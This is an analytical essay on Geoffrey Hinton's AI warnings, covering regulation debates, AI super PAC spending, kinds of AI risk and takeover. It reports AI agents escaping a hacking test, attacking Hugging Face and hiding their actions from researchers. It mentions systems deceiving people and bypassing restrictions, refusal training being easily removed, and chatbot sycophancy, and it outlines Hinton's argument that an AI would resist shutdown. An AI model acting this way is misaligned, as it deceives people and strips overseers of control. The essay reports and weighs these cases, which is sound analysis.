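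Lawmakers can respond by exempting small developers, but a sudden jump in duties gives firms a reason to stay small, as in the French study. Phasing in the duties would weaken that effect, as would setting the threshold so high that only frontier developers come near it. A company about to earn billions from a new model is unlikely to abandon it to avoid writing a safety report. Exempting small developers is a convincing answer for rules about frontier models. It is weaker for rules that apply to everyone who uses AI in hiring or lending, because small firms can cause real harm there and lawmakers can't simply exempt them.

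A related complaint is that American states are writing their own AI laws. A model on the internet is available in all 50 states, so its developer may face several definitions of the same risk and several deadlines for reporting the same accident. The strictest state can end up setting policy for people who never voted for its legislators. Where the laws are similar, a developer can comply with all of them by following the strictest, which is irritating but manageable. Where they conflict, a single national standard would help, but the conflict is a poor reason to cancel the state laws and put nothing in their place. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for harmonised rules on transparency and accountability, along with stronger public institutions to test models before release.

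Opponents also suspect that large companies want regulation because it keeps competitors out. Safety costs could have that effect, since OpenAI can afford its monitoring while a new rival might not be able to. But monitoring that takes 20 per cent of the computing it covers grows with the size of the operation, so it affects large and small developers in similar proportion. Building secure test environments is closer to a fixed cost, which favours the largest developers. A government could narrow that advantage by paying for shared test facilities or by publishing the monitoring tools for anyone to use. The suspicion is a reason to read large companies' proposals closely, but a rule that benefits OpenAI may still be a good one.

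The hardest objection is that if American companies slow down and Chinese companies don't, the world will get the same dangerous systems a little later, under a government that accepts fewer limits. In a simple game that shows the logic, each side gets 3 points if both are careful, 2 if both race, 4 if it races alone and 1 if it is careful alone. Each side scores higher by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 2 points each when they could have had 3.

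This reasoning holds only if a country that races alone gains something. If racing produces a system that nobody can control, the country that builds it loses as well, and the 4 might become a 0. Each country then does best by being careful if its rival is careful, but still does best by racing if its rival races. Each side therefore needs evidence of what the other is doing, and without inspections both could race into a result that neither wants. The original payoffs fit military and commercial advantage fairly well, and the revised payoffs fit loss of control. People who disagree about China often disagree about which danger is larger. Some rules avoid the dilemma. Requiring laboratories to protect their models from theft, for example, helps whichever country is ahead.

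### Whether Hinton has changed his position

By September 2026, some of the people building AI were themselves calling for slower development. On 12 September Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, published an essay saying that the industry must improve its models more slowly. A month earlier, Anthropic had argued that its safeguards were good enough that it didn't need to slow down. Two competitors, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI, quickly agreed with Amodei, according to CNA's *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree* (2026).

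Hinton told ABC radio in Australia that Amodei's warning was sensible. He said most experts expect AI to exceed human intelligence within a decade, and that it would be foolish to build such systems until somebody knows how to control them, Wood reported. The essay proposes three steps. Anthropic would first give outside evaluators access similar to that of its own risk teams. Leading companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety benchmarks and on limits to how fast capabilities advance. The last step is coordination with authoritarian governments, including China's, though Amodei expects only limited results from it.

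The agreement between companies would need an exemption from antitrust law, as Amodei concedes, because competition rules generally forbid rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. In this case an existing regulation keeps AI development moving fast, which contradicts the opponents' view that every rule slows it down.

Whether slowing down is worth it depends on what the extra time achieves. Let b be the benefit that AI brings in a year, L the loss from a catastrophe and Δp the amount by which a delay of t years lowers the chance of one. A delay pays if

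Δp × L > b × t

If the catastrophe would do as much harm as a thousand years of benefits would do good, a one-year delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by more than 0.1 percentage points. Nobody can measure whether a delay would meet this seemingly low threshold, because Hinton himself places the probability only somewhere well above 1 per cent and well below 99. A delay might not lower the probability at all if laboratories do no useful safety research during that year, and could even raise it if less careful developers catch up.

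Hinton's support for slowing AI down is compatible with his Geneva talk, which left room for it, but his emphasis has changed. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reports that he briefed US senators at the Capitol on 16 September. In a podcast interview three weeks later, he backed a proposal he had heard at a closed briefing for senators, which would require developers of frontier models to prove them safe before release, as drug companies must do for the US Food and Drug Administration. According to *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), an account of the interview on the Chinese business site Huxiu, he thinks there may be only a year or two left to prepare. The proposal is more specific than anything in the reports of the Geneva talk, and it would slow releases whenever the proof took time.

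In the same interview he said that AI can't really stop and shouldn't, because it is too valuable in medicine, science and education. He can hold this view and still call superintelligence foolish to build, if developers can pursue the useful systems without the dangerous one. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from 30 November, similarly calls for smarter AI and for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. For narrow systems, such as one that reads X-rays, separating the useful from the dangerous only requires directing development. It is harder for general-purpose models, because the training that makes a model better at medical research tends to make it better at most other things, including hacking. A government that wanted to keep such a model below some level of ability would have to accept slower progress in medicine.

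## Who pays to persuade the public that regulation slows progress?

Most of the disclosed money comes from a few American technology investors and executives. Leading the Future, the largest political network fighting strict AI rules, had reported raising about $81 million by early December 2026, roughly 93 per cent of it from four people. These sums support Hinton's remark in Geneva that huge investments were going into the cause. They are weaker evidence that the money goes into persuading the public that regulation slows progress, because much of it paid for advertisements that never mention AI. A rival network that Anthropic helps to fund also spent heavily.

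### What each kind of spender must disclose

Companies that lobby Congress or US federal agencies report every quarter how much they spent and which issues and bills they raised. Meta reported about $24 million for 2024, and OpenAI about $1.8 million. Each total covers every issue the company raised, so nobody can separate the money spent on AI from the money spent on privacy or tax. The EU requires less detail. Companies must join its Transparency Register before meeting a commissioner and estimate their yearly lobbying costs, often as a broad range. These filings cover efforts to influence officials, while Hinton's claim was about persuading the public.

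Super PACs are US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. They report their donors and spending to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). A non-profit "social welfare" group, or 501(c)(4), can also advertise, but does not have to name its donors. If it gives money to a super PAC, the super PAC reports only the group's name, and campaigners call such funding dark money. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, points out that the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 that government can require political spenders to disclose their donors. Bills to require this have passed the House several times without becoming law.

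Funding for research is the hardest to trace. Private foundations list their grants in their tax returns, but no general law requires an American think tank to disclose which company paid for a report.

### The money against strict rules

Leading the Future started in August 2025 and copies the structure of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. A lead committee raises money and passes it to Think Big, which targets Democratic voters, and American Mission, which targets Republican voters. The network wants a single federal framework that would override stricter state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, according to *Leading the Future*, part of Molly White's tracker at Citation Needed. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $12.5 million each from their own money. The network spent $37.6 million on 50 federal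 races.

Its organisers claim that the network and its affiliates have raised much more than that, over $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), published five days before Hinton's talk. The lead committee's filings to the end of March showed about $75.5 million, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026). Pledges may explain part of the gap. Another part probably went to the network's non-profit arm, Build American AI, which held about $50 million at the end of August, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026). The non-profit does not disclose its donors, so it is unclear whether the same four people funded it.

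Some of the payments, like the gifts, are hard to trace. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an investigation by The Intercept, reports that Leading the Future sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and that a watchdog alleges this broke the disclosure rules.

Meta has set aside large sums for political committees but spent little of the money. An online tracker, *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, lists $45 million for its committee American Tech Excellence and $20 million for another, META California, and describes both as dormant. Two more Meta committees work on state races in Texas and Illinois. By June 2026, the four committees had spent a total of $1.9 million.

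Other campaigns aim more directly at public opinion. MediaPost's *Group Initiates $100M Ad Campaign Promoting Trump's AI Agenda* reports that Taylor Budowich, a former White House deputy chief of staff, started a $100 million campaign through the Innovation Council to promote President Trump's AI agenda, which includes stopping state safety laws. TechNet, an association of technology executives, has a $25 million initiative on the benefits of AI.

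These sums are large for one industry's cause but small for American politics. All super PACs together raised $1.1 billion in 2025, according to the FEC's *Summary of PAC Activity*, so Leading the Future's $50 million that year was nearly 5 per cent of the total. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reported that AI super PACs on both sides spent $79 million on congressional races over the whole election cycle. Spending on political advertising of all kinds had passed $11 billion by then, so the AI groups' share was under 1 per cent.

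### What the advertisements say

Kolina Koltai of the investigative group Bellingcat examined more than 300 online video campaigns for *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (2026) and found that the ads often don't mention AI. Think Big praised Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat, because he "fought back against MAGA", Trump's political movement. American Mission promoted Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, as a "MAGA warrior". Leading the Future funded both. Pro-regulation committees also praised or attacked Trump depending on which voters they wanted to reach. The Texas Tribune (2026) noted that groups in both camps use generic names, such as Jobs and Democracy PAC, that hide their link to the industry.

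An advertisement of this kind can help elect a legislator who opposes AI rules, but it can't convince viewers that rules slow progress, because they never hear that argument.

The message Hinton objected to appears mostly in policy campaigns. Leading the Future says it exists to fight policies that "stifle innovation", help China pull ahead in AI or hold back the technology's benefits, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). That is close to the brake in Hinton's account. Newsio's *AI super PAC launches $10 million campaign pushing ‘uniform’ national policy* (2025) reported that the network began a $10 million campaign for a uniform national policy in November 2025. Building America's Future, a pro-Trump group that bought television time for the same cause, argues that separate state laws would hand innovation to China, according to the Daily Caller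 News Foundation. In Kansas, a conservative group called Alliance for a Better Future promoted AI while warning that left-wing politicians would regulate it for their own benefit.

Most of these groups say they want one federal standard, so Hinton's phrase "no steering wheel" overstates their official position. How much it overstates their real position depends on what standard they would accept. A demanding federal law could add to developers' duties, while a weak one that overrode state laws would remove most of them.

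Other advertisements present AI as useful without discussing regulation. The first one from TechNet's AI for America, a $25 million initiative, is about solving major problems and includes a statement that companies should develop AI responsibly. Marketing agencies also pay social media personalities to carry political messages about AI, according to a WIRED article reposted by the campaign group Tech Oversight (2026). Many of those personalities don't always disclose who is paying, so nobody has a reliable total for this spending.

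By late summer the argument had moved to data centres. Build American AI campaigned in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin, arguing that America could build the infrastructure to lead in AI and still protect communities. It praised the governor of Texas for making companies pay for their own infrastructure. The group was by then advertising in favour of a regulation, presumably because voters had become hostile to data centres.

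### The money for stricter rules

Public First, the rival network, has a similar design. Its non-profit parent, Public First Action, gives money to a lead super PAC and to one committee for each party. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reports that by the end of June 2026 the parent said it had raised over $80 million, a quarter of it in the previous ten days. Anthropic had given $20 million by then. Koltai puts Anthropic's total at $40 million by November, which would bring the group's receipts to at least $100 million.

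Anthropic barred Public First Action from spending its gifts on elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) in The Intercept. A spokesman told CNBC, in an article reposted by Rep. Lieu's office, that the first $20 million was for educating the public about AI policy. Anthropic is therefore also paying to persuade the public, but in favour of regulation. Its gifts can still support election spending indirectly, because they cover educational work and so leave the group more of its other money for elections.

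Anthropic's staff also gave directly to the super PACs. Dario Amodei gave $1 million, and employees' gifts totaled about $3.2 million by October, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*.

The safety side has been less open about its election money than the other side. Public First Action passed about $24 million to its super PACs, by Koltai's figures. None of that should have come from Anthropic, so it came from donors whom the group doesn't name, while four named people supplied nearly all of Leading the Future's election money. Transformer, a publication on the politics of AI, criticized this lack of disclosure in *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*, when the undisclosed part was at least $5.5 million. Public First Action told the publication that it does not comment on its donors.

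Philanthropists also pay for much of the research and campaigning in favour of caution. In 2021, Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum network, gave cryptocurrency then worth more than $600 million to the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has supported AI safety research and policy groups for years, mainly with the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Only a fraction of this money goes to campaigns, so counting all of it as advertising spending would be misleading. Still, anyone who discounts a think tank's report because a technology company paid for it should also question reports that philanthropists fund.

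Opponents of strict rules have about three times as much money as supporters, going by announced totals. Leading the Future's $140 million, the Innovation Council's $100 million and Meta's $65 million come to $305 million, against roughly $100 million for Public First Action. But much of the larger sum is still unspent. In federal races, where filings record actual payments, Leading the Future spent $37.6 million and Public First had spent $23.3 million by 22 October, a ratio of about 1.6 to 1. Hinton was right about the scale of the money, but he did not mention the well-funded campaign for his own side.

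### Whether the companies put profit first

Hinton told Fortune that the owners of AI companies pay for research mainly to make money in the short term (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies aren’t concerned with the AI endgame*). The article appeared in March 2026, but the magazine had published a version in August 2025, so the remark may well be older. He said researchers follow their curiosity from one problem to the next, without starting from the question of humanity's future.

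The article includes no reply from the companies, which generally say that they have a public purpose. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, whose directors may weigh that purpose against shareholders' returns, and OpenAI describes its mission as ensuring that advanced AI benefits all of humanity. OpenAI's decision in September to hold back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, is better evidence than such statements, which are easy to make. A company that cared only about the next few months' sales would have had a strong reason to release the model.

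The donations to Leading the Future fit Hinton's account only in part. Andreessen and Horowitz invest in AI start-ups, so a law that raised those firms' costs could reduce the value of their investments. But venture capitalists often wait years for a return, so their commercial interest is not especially short-term. They may also sincerely believe that strict rules would do harm.

Some critics are similarly suspicious of Anthropic's giving and think the company wants rules that would suit its own business. Anthropic said it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while others made AI policy, according to a public radio report on WYSU's website (2026). White said in the report that the fight "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic".

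### How the chosen candidates fared

The most expensive contest over AI regulation took place in June, in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. Alex Bores, a state legislator, had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier models. Think Big spent $8.2 million opposing him, and Public First's Democratic committee spent $13.2 million supporting him. Bores lost, even though the side that wanted regulation spent about 60 per cent more. Leading the Future had kept out the co-author of a law it disliked, but Stan reports that the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Bores told The Intercept that the money had drawn more attention to AI as a political issue.

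After that, the networks mostly avoided close races. Sledge found that by late October only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The most Leading the Future spent on such a race was $4.8 million, to support Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline".

Public First's record was mixed. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that Public First spent $600,000 against Gabe Evans, a Republican congressman in Colorado, who lost his seat. It also spent $960,000 to help Rhett Marques through a Republican primary in Alabama, but he lost in November. The Guardrails Alliance, a separate group of workers and activists who want stronger rules, spent $612,000 in North Carolina against Laurie Buckhout, who also lost. Leading the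 Future had supported Buckhout in her primary.

A super PAC's overall win rate is a poor guide to its influence. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026), White shows why with the figures for Fairshake, the model for Leading the Future. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was already the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 that were competitive. Combining them gives

(74 + 10) ÷ (74 + 18) ≈ 0.91

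or a success rate of 91 per cent. A committee can push this number up by giving small sums to candidates who are going to win anyway.

The losses are also hard to interpret because Democrats won control of Congress that night, as Chow (2026) reported in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*. Leading the Future had spent $18.8 million supporting Republicans and $10.6 million supporting Democrats, so it would probably have lost some races even if no voter had cared about AI. Ballot measures are a cleaner test because they carry no party label. Voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 of them, according to Stan. Those votes show strong opposition to the buildings, which people may dislike for their noise or electricity use, but they were not votes on testing frontier models.

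### Whether the persuasion works

American opinion favoured regulation before most of this advertising began. In April and May 2025 Gallup asked 3,128 US adults whether they would rather keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible, even if that meant fewer rules. Eighty per cent chose the rules and 9 per cent chose speed. The result is unusually relevant to Hinton's claim because Gallup told people that rules might slow AI down. Support would probably be lower for a particular law with a stated cost.

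*These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) cites a September 2026 CNN poll, taken a year after Leading the Future started, in which more than 75 per cent of Americans had fears and concerns about the growth of AI. People can worry about AI without supporting regulation, and Gallup had asked a different question, so the two polls can't show whether opinion changed between them. Still, they make it unlikely that the campaign has won over most of the public. OpenAI's Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

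Even a large change in opinion would not prove that the advertisements caused it. A campaign's effect is the difference between what people think after seeing it and what they would have thought without it, and nobody can observe the latter. Comparing places with more and less advertising doesn't solve the problem, because donors choose where to spend. Whatever its real effect, their money will look ineffective if they spend it on struggling candidates and effective if they spend it on likely winners.

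Experiments avoid this by choosing at random who gets the message. In 2018 the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments on campaign contact in American elections. Their best estimate was that contact had, on average, no effect on which candidate people chose in a general election. They found more persuasion in primaries and ballot measures, where voters can't rely on party labels. That fits the networks' decision to concentrate on primaries, although the bigger spender can still lose a primary, as happened in New York.

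Money can also affect policy without changing any voter's mind. White argues that much of Fairshake's power in Congress comes from lawmakers' fear of it. Lawmakers who have seen a group spend $8 million against a legislator who wrote an AI law may decide not to write one, regardless of the polls. Nobody can count the bills that legislators never introduced, so this influence could be large without showing up in election results.

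## What are Hinton's three kinds of AI danger?

Hinton sorts the dangers of AI by their cause. People can use AI to do harm on purpose, with fake videos, new viruses or cyberattacks. Researchers call this malicious use. Companies can do harm unintentionally through products they build for profit, such as feeds that divide their audiences or image generators that produce illegal pictures. AI systems could also act against people on their own. The first two kinds are already doing damage. Hinton's most frightening example of malicious use is amateurs making viruses, but the best experiment so far found no significant help from AI.

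### Where the list comes from

Neither AFP's report in Digital Journal nor Okic mentions this list. DataFunTalk's *Hinton Warns*, a machine-made summary of an article for data scientists, is the only account that places it in Geneva. The summary includes technical remarks missing from the news reports, such as Hinton's complaint that today's image generators use only half of the wake-sleep algorithm, a training method that he and three colleagues published in 1995. It also describes a ceremony for his and Sejnowski's award, where he called "artificial general intelligence" a stupid term because it treats intelligence as a single quantity, like temperature. These details suggest that somebody worked from the event itself. But summarising software can easily turn scattered remarks into a list, so it is unclear whether Hinton used the three headings himself.

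In other talks, Hinton usually names two kinds of risk. He told Fortune that bad actors misusing AI, which is already happening, differs greatly from the threat from the technology itself. He made the same distinction to the comedian Jon Stewart in The Weekly Show with Jon Stewart's *AI* (2025), and called misuse more urgent. He
grouped the risks by timing when he spoke to Canadian senators, according to the Senate of Canada transcript. He said that echo chambers, mass surveillance and phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money) had already arrived, that terrible new viruses and weapons that choose their own targets might come soon, and that loss of control was a longer-term threat.

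Hinton doesn't list harm from commercial products as a separate category in these talks, but he gives plenty of examples. He told the senators that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, makes money by doing things that are bad for people. He also said it ought to be a crime to release a chatbot without extensive tests of whether it might encourage suicide. He thinks regulation should make doing good the only way to make a lot of money. The threefold list therefore represents his opinions fairly, whether or not he drew it up himself. Treating products separately is useful because the people who make them rarely want to hurt anyone, so hunting for criminals won't help much with a harmful social media feed, though changing what is profitable might.

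### How other reports sort the dangers

The closest rival to Hinton's classification is in the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition, according to AI Info Trend's *What the 2026 International AI Safety Report Reveals About Emerging Risks*. The report divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malfunctions range from ordinary unreliability, such as wrong medical advice, to loss of control. Systemic risks are the effects of widespread AI use on society, for example on employment.

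The International AI Safety Report has no heading for profit. A chatbot that encouraged a suicide would probably count as a malfunction in the report, whereas Hinton would blame a company that released it too soon to make money. Hinton's list also includes the recommendation systems that choose what people see on social media, which the report largely leaves out because it covers only general-purpose AI.

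The UN's 40-member scientific panel groups AI dangers by area of life. According to UN News (2026), the headings in the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) include economic implications, security, human rights and democracy, and child safety. These headings help governments because a ministry can quickly find the problems it is responsible for. They are less useful for choosing a remedy, because a heading such as "security" can include both a criminal's attack and a laboratory accident.

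### Cases that fit two headings

The attack on Hugging Face in July, when OpenAI's models escaped from a hacking test, was an accident of that sort. Ma reports that hundreds of AI agents took part, and that Hinton said they had learned to collaborate and had hidden their actions from the researchers.

The break-in at Hugging Face did the damage of a cyberattack, one of Hinton's standard examples of malicious use, but the cause was AI acting on its own, since nobody had asked the agents to do it. The difference may not matter to the victim, because the same defenses keep out both kinds of intruder, but it matters a great deal for prevention. The police can arrest a hacker, but here the remedy was for OpenAI to build a more secure test environment and find out why its agents had misbehaved.

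Malicious use can also lead to AI acting on its own. Hinton points out that somebody like Vladimir Putin could give an AI a harmful goal. The system might then escape its owner's control. In Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), Hinton suggests making sure that the most powerful systems are benevolent, so that they can restrain the ones that bad actors train.

Who counts as a bad actor is partly a political judgement. A government that uses AI to watch its citizens, or buys weapons that choose their own targets, may not be breaking its own laws. Hinton regards both as dangers, but such a government does not consider either to be misuse.

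### Malicious use in cyberattacks, elections and biology

On 24 November 2026, the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in attacks using AI agents since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to commercial models. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

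Cheaper attacks can do a lot of damage even when the methods are old. A criminal who thinks only about money will attack when

p × G > c

where p is the chance of success, G the gain and c the cost of trying. Suppose a small firm would pay a $20,000 ransom and an attack has a 1 per cent chance of working. The attempt is worth $200 on average. If it takes $500 of a skilled hacker's time, nobody will bother, but if an AI agent can do it for $50, every such firm is worth a try. The new victims are likely to be small businesses and town councils, which are often the least able to follow good security practice.

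Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, but Hinton told the senators that this training is fairly easy to overcome. A user can trick the model, and anyone who has downloaded its weights can train it to stop refusing. This probably helps explain why attackers like open models.

Watching what users do has limits too. A senator asked Hinton about the shooting at Tumbler Ridge in British Columbia, where an AI company had not alerted the authorities to the killer. Hinton guessed that thousands or tens of thousands of other users looked just as alarming. If 10,000 users fit the profile and one of them kills, a company that reports them all will be wrong 9,999 times. Nobody outside the company can check his guess, but any search for a few killers among millions of users has this problem.

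Hinton is least convincing on elections, which he ranked as the most urgent problem. He told the senators that people from the data firm Cambridge Analytica had "corrupted Brexit". The UK's Information Commissioner investigated the firm and reported in 2020 that it had not taken part in the referendum campaign, apart from some early enquiries. Hinton also thought the real purpose of the US Department of Government Efficiency was probably to collect data for corrupting American elections, but he gave no evidence. AI makes deceptive material cheaper to produce, but it may not change many votes, since ordinary campaigning had little effect in the 49 field experiments that Kalla and Broockman combined.

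*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 153 novices worked in a real laboratory, randomly assigned to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. Together, their tasks resembled building a virus from its genetic code. Four people in the AI group (about 5 per cent) completed the core tasks, compared with five (nearly 7 per cent) in the internet-only group.

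With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models of mid-2025 may have helped beginners a little, but they did not give them a virologist's skills. The trial is weaker evidence about trained biologists, who already have the manual skills that most of the novices lacked.

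It also provides little evidence about the models of late 2026. In its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated the model as having reached its lower threshold for biological and chemical risk, which concerns known weapons. In November the company judged that its more capable Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold, which concerns novel ones. These are a developer's precautionary judgements about its own products. They don't show that a novice with such a model would succeed in a laboratory, and somebody needs to repeat the trial with current models to find out.

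In the conference interview that Digital Watch published, Hinton said that each threat of this kind needs its own remedy. For viruses, he wants companies that make custom genetic sequences to check what they are making. He said "people don't do that yet", which is too sweeping, because members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, have screened orders since 2009. But not every supplier belongs to it, so a determined customer can look for one that doesn't check.

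### Harm from products built for profit

Most social media feeds rank posts by how likely each user is to react to them. In simplified form,

score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply)

where P is the predicted chance of each reaction and the weights reflect how much the company values it. Say a like counts for 1 and a reply for 10. A pleasant post with a 10 per cent chance of a like and a 1 per cent chance of a reply scores 0.2. An infuriating post with a 4 per cent chance of each scores 0.44 and goes to the top. The company wants people to stay and see more advertisements, and it can end up promoting anger without anyone having chosen to.

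Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) found this pattern on Twitter, now X, in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. They compared the posts the algorithm chose for each user with those the user would have seen in chronological order. Among political posts, 62 per cent of the algorithm's choices expressed anger, against 52 per cent in the chronological feed. The algorithm's choices were also more often hostile to the other side. Users did not prefer the political posts the algorithm picked for them.

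It is harder to show that such feeds make people more divided. For *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues moved some Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months during the 2020 US election. These users spent much less time on the platforms, and on Facebook they saw less uncivil content and more content from moderate friends. Their political attitudes did not change significantly. Meta had emergency measures against misinformation for part of that time, so the ordinary feed probably contained less misinformation than usual. The chronological feed also showed people more political and untrustworthy material, which could have cancelled out some of the benefit.

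A later experiment changed only where hostile posts appeared in people's feeds. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues gave 1,256 users of X a browser extension that moved these posts up or down for ten days during the 2024 campaign. Users who saw less hostility felt about two points warmer towards the opposing party on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more felt about two points colder. The change was small, but the experiment was short and covered only one platform.

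Hinton told the senators that AI had "already created divisive echo chambers". The experiments support a weaker claim, that feeds favor hostile content, which makes people dislike their opponents somewhat more. The experiments can't show how much feeds have divided whole countries, because politicians and journalists also adapt to what the algorithm promotes, and that affects people who never use social media. On the other hand, Americans' dislike of the opposing party was growing well before these feeds existed.

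The numbers for AI-made sexual images are much starker. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material and gets it removed, identified 3,440 AI-generated videos of such abuse in 2025, compared with 13 the year before. Its analysts counted only the videos they came across, so the real total must be higher. The United Nations panel says AI-made abuse material and sexual deepfakes are circulating more widely, and that women and children suffer most.

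Much of this material comes from criminals using software they have adapted themselves, which makes it malicious use. Another large batch came from a mainstream product, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Around the new year of 2026, users of X found that Grok would undress people in photographs on request. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that it produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including around 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group extrapolated from a sample of 20,000 images, so its figure for children rests on only about a hundred pictures. "Sexualised" also includes many images that would be legal in most countries. The number of images was still enormous, and it fell after the company restricted the feature. Users who made these requests were misusing the product, but the company had made it very easy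 to do so.

Chatbots can also harm the people who use them. The UN panel links sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, to several serious mental health incidents, including deaths. This tendency probably comes partly from training on people's ratings, which tend to be higher for answers that agree with them. The panel says more than a billion people now talk to chatbots every week, and a handful of known cases can't show how common such harm is. Some users would have fallen ill anyway, and others may have got help because a chatbot suggested it.

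### When countries cooperate

Hinton believes that countries cooperate where their interests agree and only pretend to where they don't. DataFunTalk's summary applies this to AI that acts on its own, which every nation fears. In a fuller version, he told Canadian senators that governments would also cooperate to stop some malicious uses of AI, such as terrorists making viruses. He expects no real cooperation on others, including cyberattacks, election interference and autonomous weapons, because governments use these against each other.

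On takeover by AI, he told Stewart that if China worked out how to make a very intelligent AI that didn't want to take over, it would gladly tell everyone else, because it would not want an American system to take over either. In One Decision's *The AI Threat No One Knows How to Stop* (2025), he compares this with the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union worked together to prevent a nuclear war. He hopes for joint research but does not expect a disarmament treaty for AI. Nuclear weapons are good only for blowing things up, whereas AI is too useful to give up, and inspectors would need access to all of a country's servers.

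Hinton's comparison with the Cold War is a good one, although he told the senators that this cooperation took place in the 1950s, and the best examples came later. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had brought them close to war, and agreed in 1971 to warn each other of nuclear accidents. They did both while building more missiles, which shows that enemies can share safety measures without trusting each other, but also suggests that they may need a serious scare before they do.

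A country gives up much less by sharing a safety technique than by slowing down, so Hinton has chosen the easier kind of cooperation. But some alignment research also makes models more useful, and a government might hesitate to hand that to a rival. Governments also have to believe in the danger before they can share an interest in preventing it. Experts from the United States, China and Russia sit on the UN panel, which reported that there are no reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI systems. But they serve as individuals, and when the General Assembly voted to appoint the panel in February 2026, the United States was one of two countries that voted against. That month, participants at a Washington seminar on the International AI Safety Report were still calling for stronger coordination between countries, according to *Experts examine AI's potential risks* (Xu, 2026).

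History supports Hinton's view of viruses. In 2004 the UN Security Council voted unanimously to require every state to keep biological, chemical and nuclear weapons away from terrorists and other private groups. Governments have been less strict about their own weapons. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly ran a huge programme to make them, and the treaty still has no inspection system.

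He is too pessimistic, at least about cyberattacks by criminals. Under the Budapest Convention of 2001, dozens of countries help each other collect electronic evidence and pursue hackers. Three officials of the International Monetary Fund argued in May 2026, in an article that DebateUS reposted, that AI-assisted attacks call for more such cooperation. Banks share software and cloud providers with energy and telecommunications companies, so one weakness can cause failures in many places at once. Even governments that spy on each other have an interest in preventing such failures.

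Rivals have also occasionally limited their own attacks. In 2015 the United States and China agreed not to steal each other's trade secrets by hacking. Security companies saw fewer Chinese intrusions for a while, but American officials later accused China of breaking the agreement. Russia and China have never joined the Budapest Convention, and a gang that attacks only foreigners can live safely in a country whose government tolerates the attacks.

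## Can people coexist with an AI more intelligent than they are?

Nobody knows, as Hinton said in Geneva. He has good reasons to think that an AI far more intelligent than people could take control if it had a motive, and that many goals would give it one. He has less evidence that developers will build systems with such goals. In 2026 AI systems deceived people and bypassed restrictions, in tests and in real incidents, but as far as anyone knows they did so to complete particular tasks, not to gain power over people.

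Hinton fears an AI takeover, in which AI systems rather than people hold decisive control over what happens. He has set out his argument in parts, over many talks. He says digital systems will become more intelligent than people because they can pool their knowledge. Staying switched on and gaining control will help a system achieve its goals, he argues, and it will be able to talk people out of stopping it. Because less intelligent beings rarely keep their freedom among far more intelligent ones, he thinks people should build AI that cares about them while they still can.

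### How copies of a model pool what they learn

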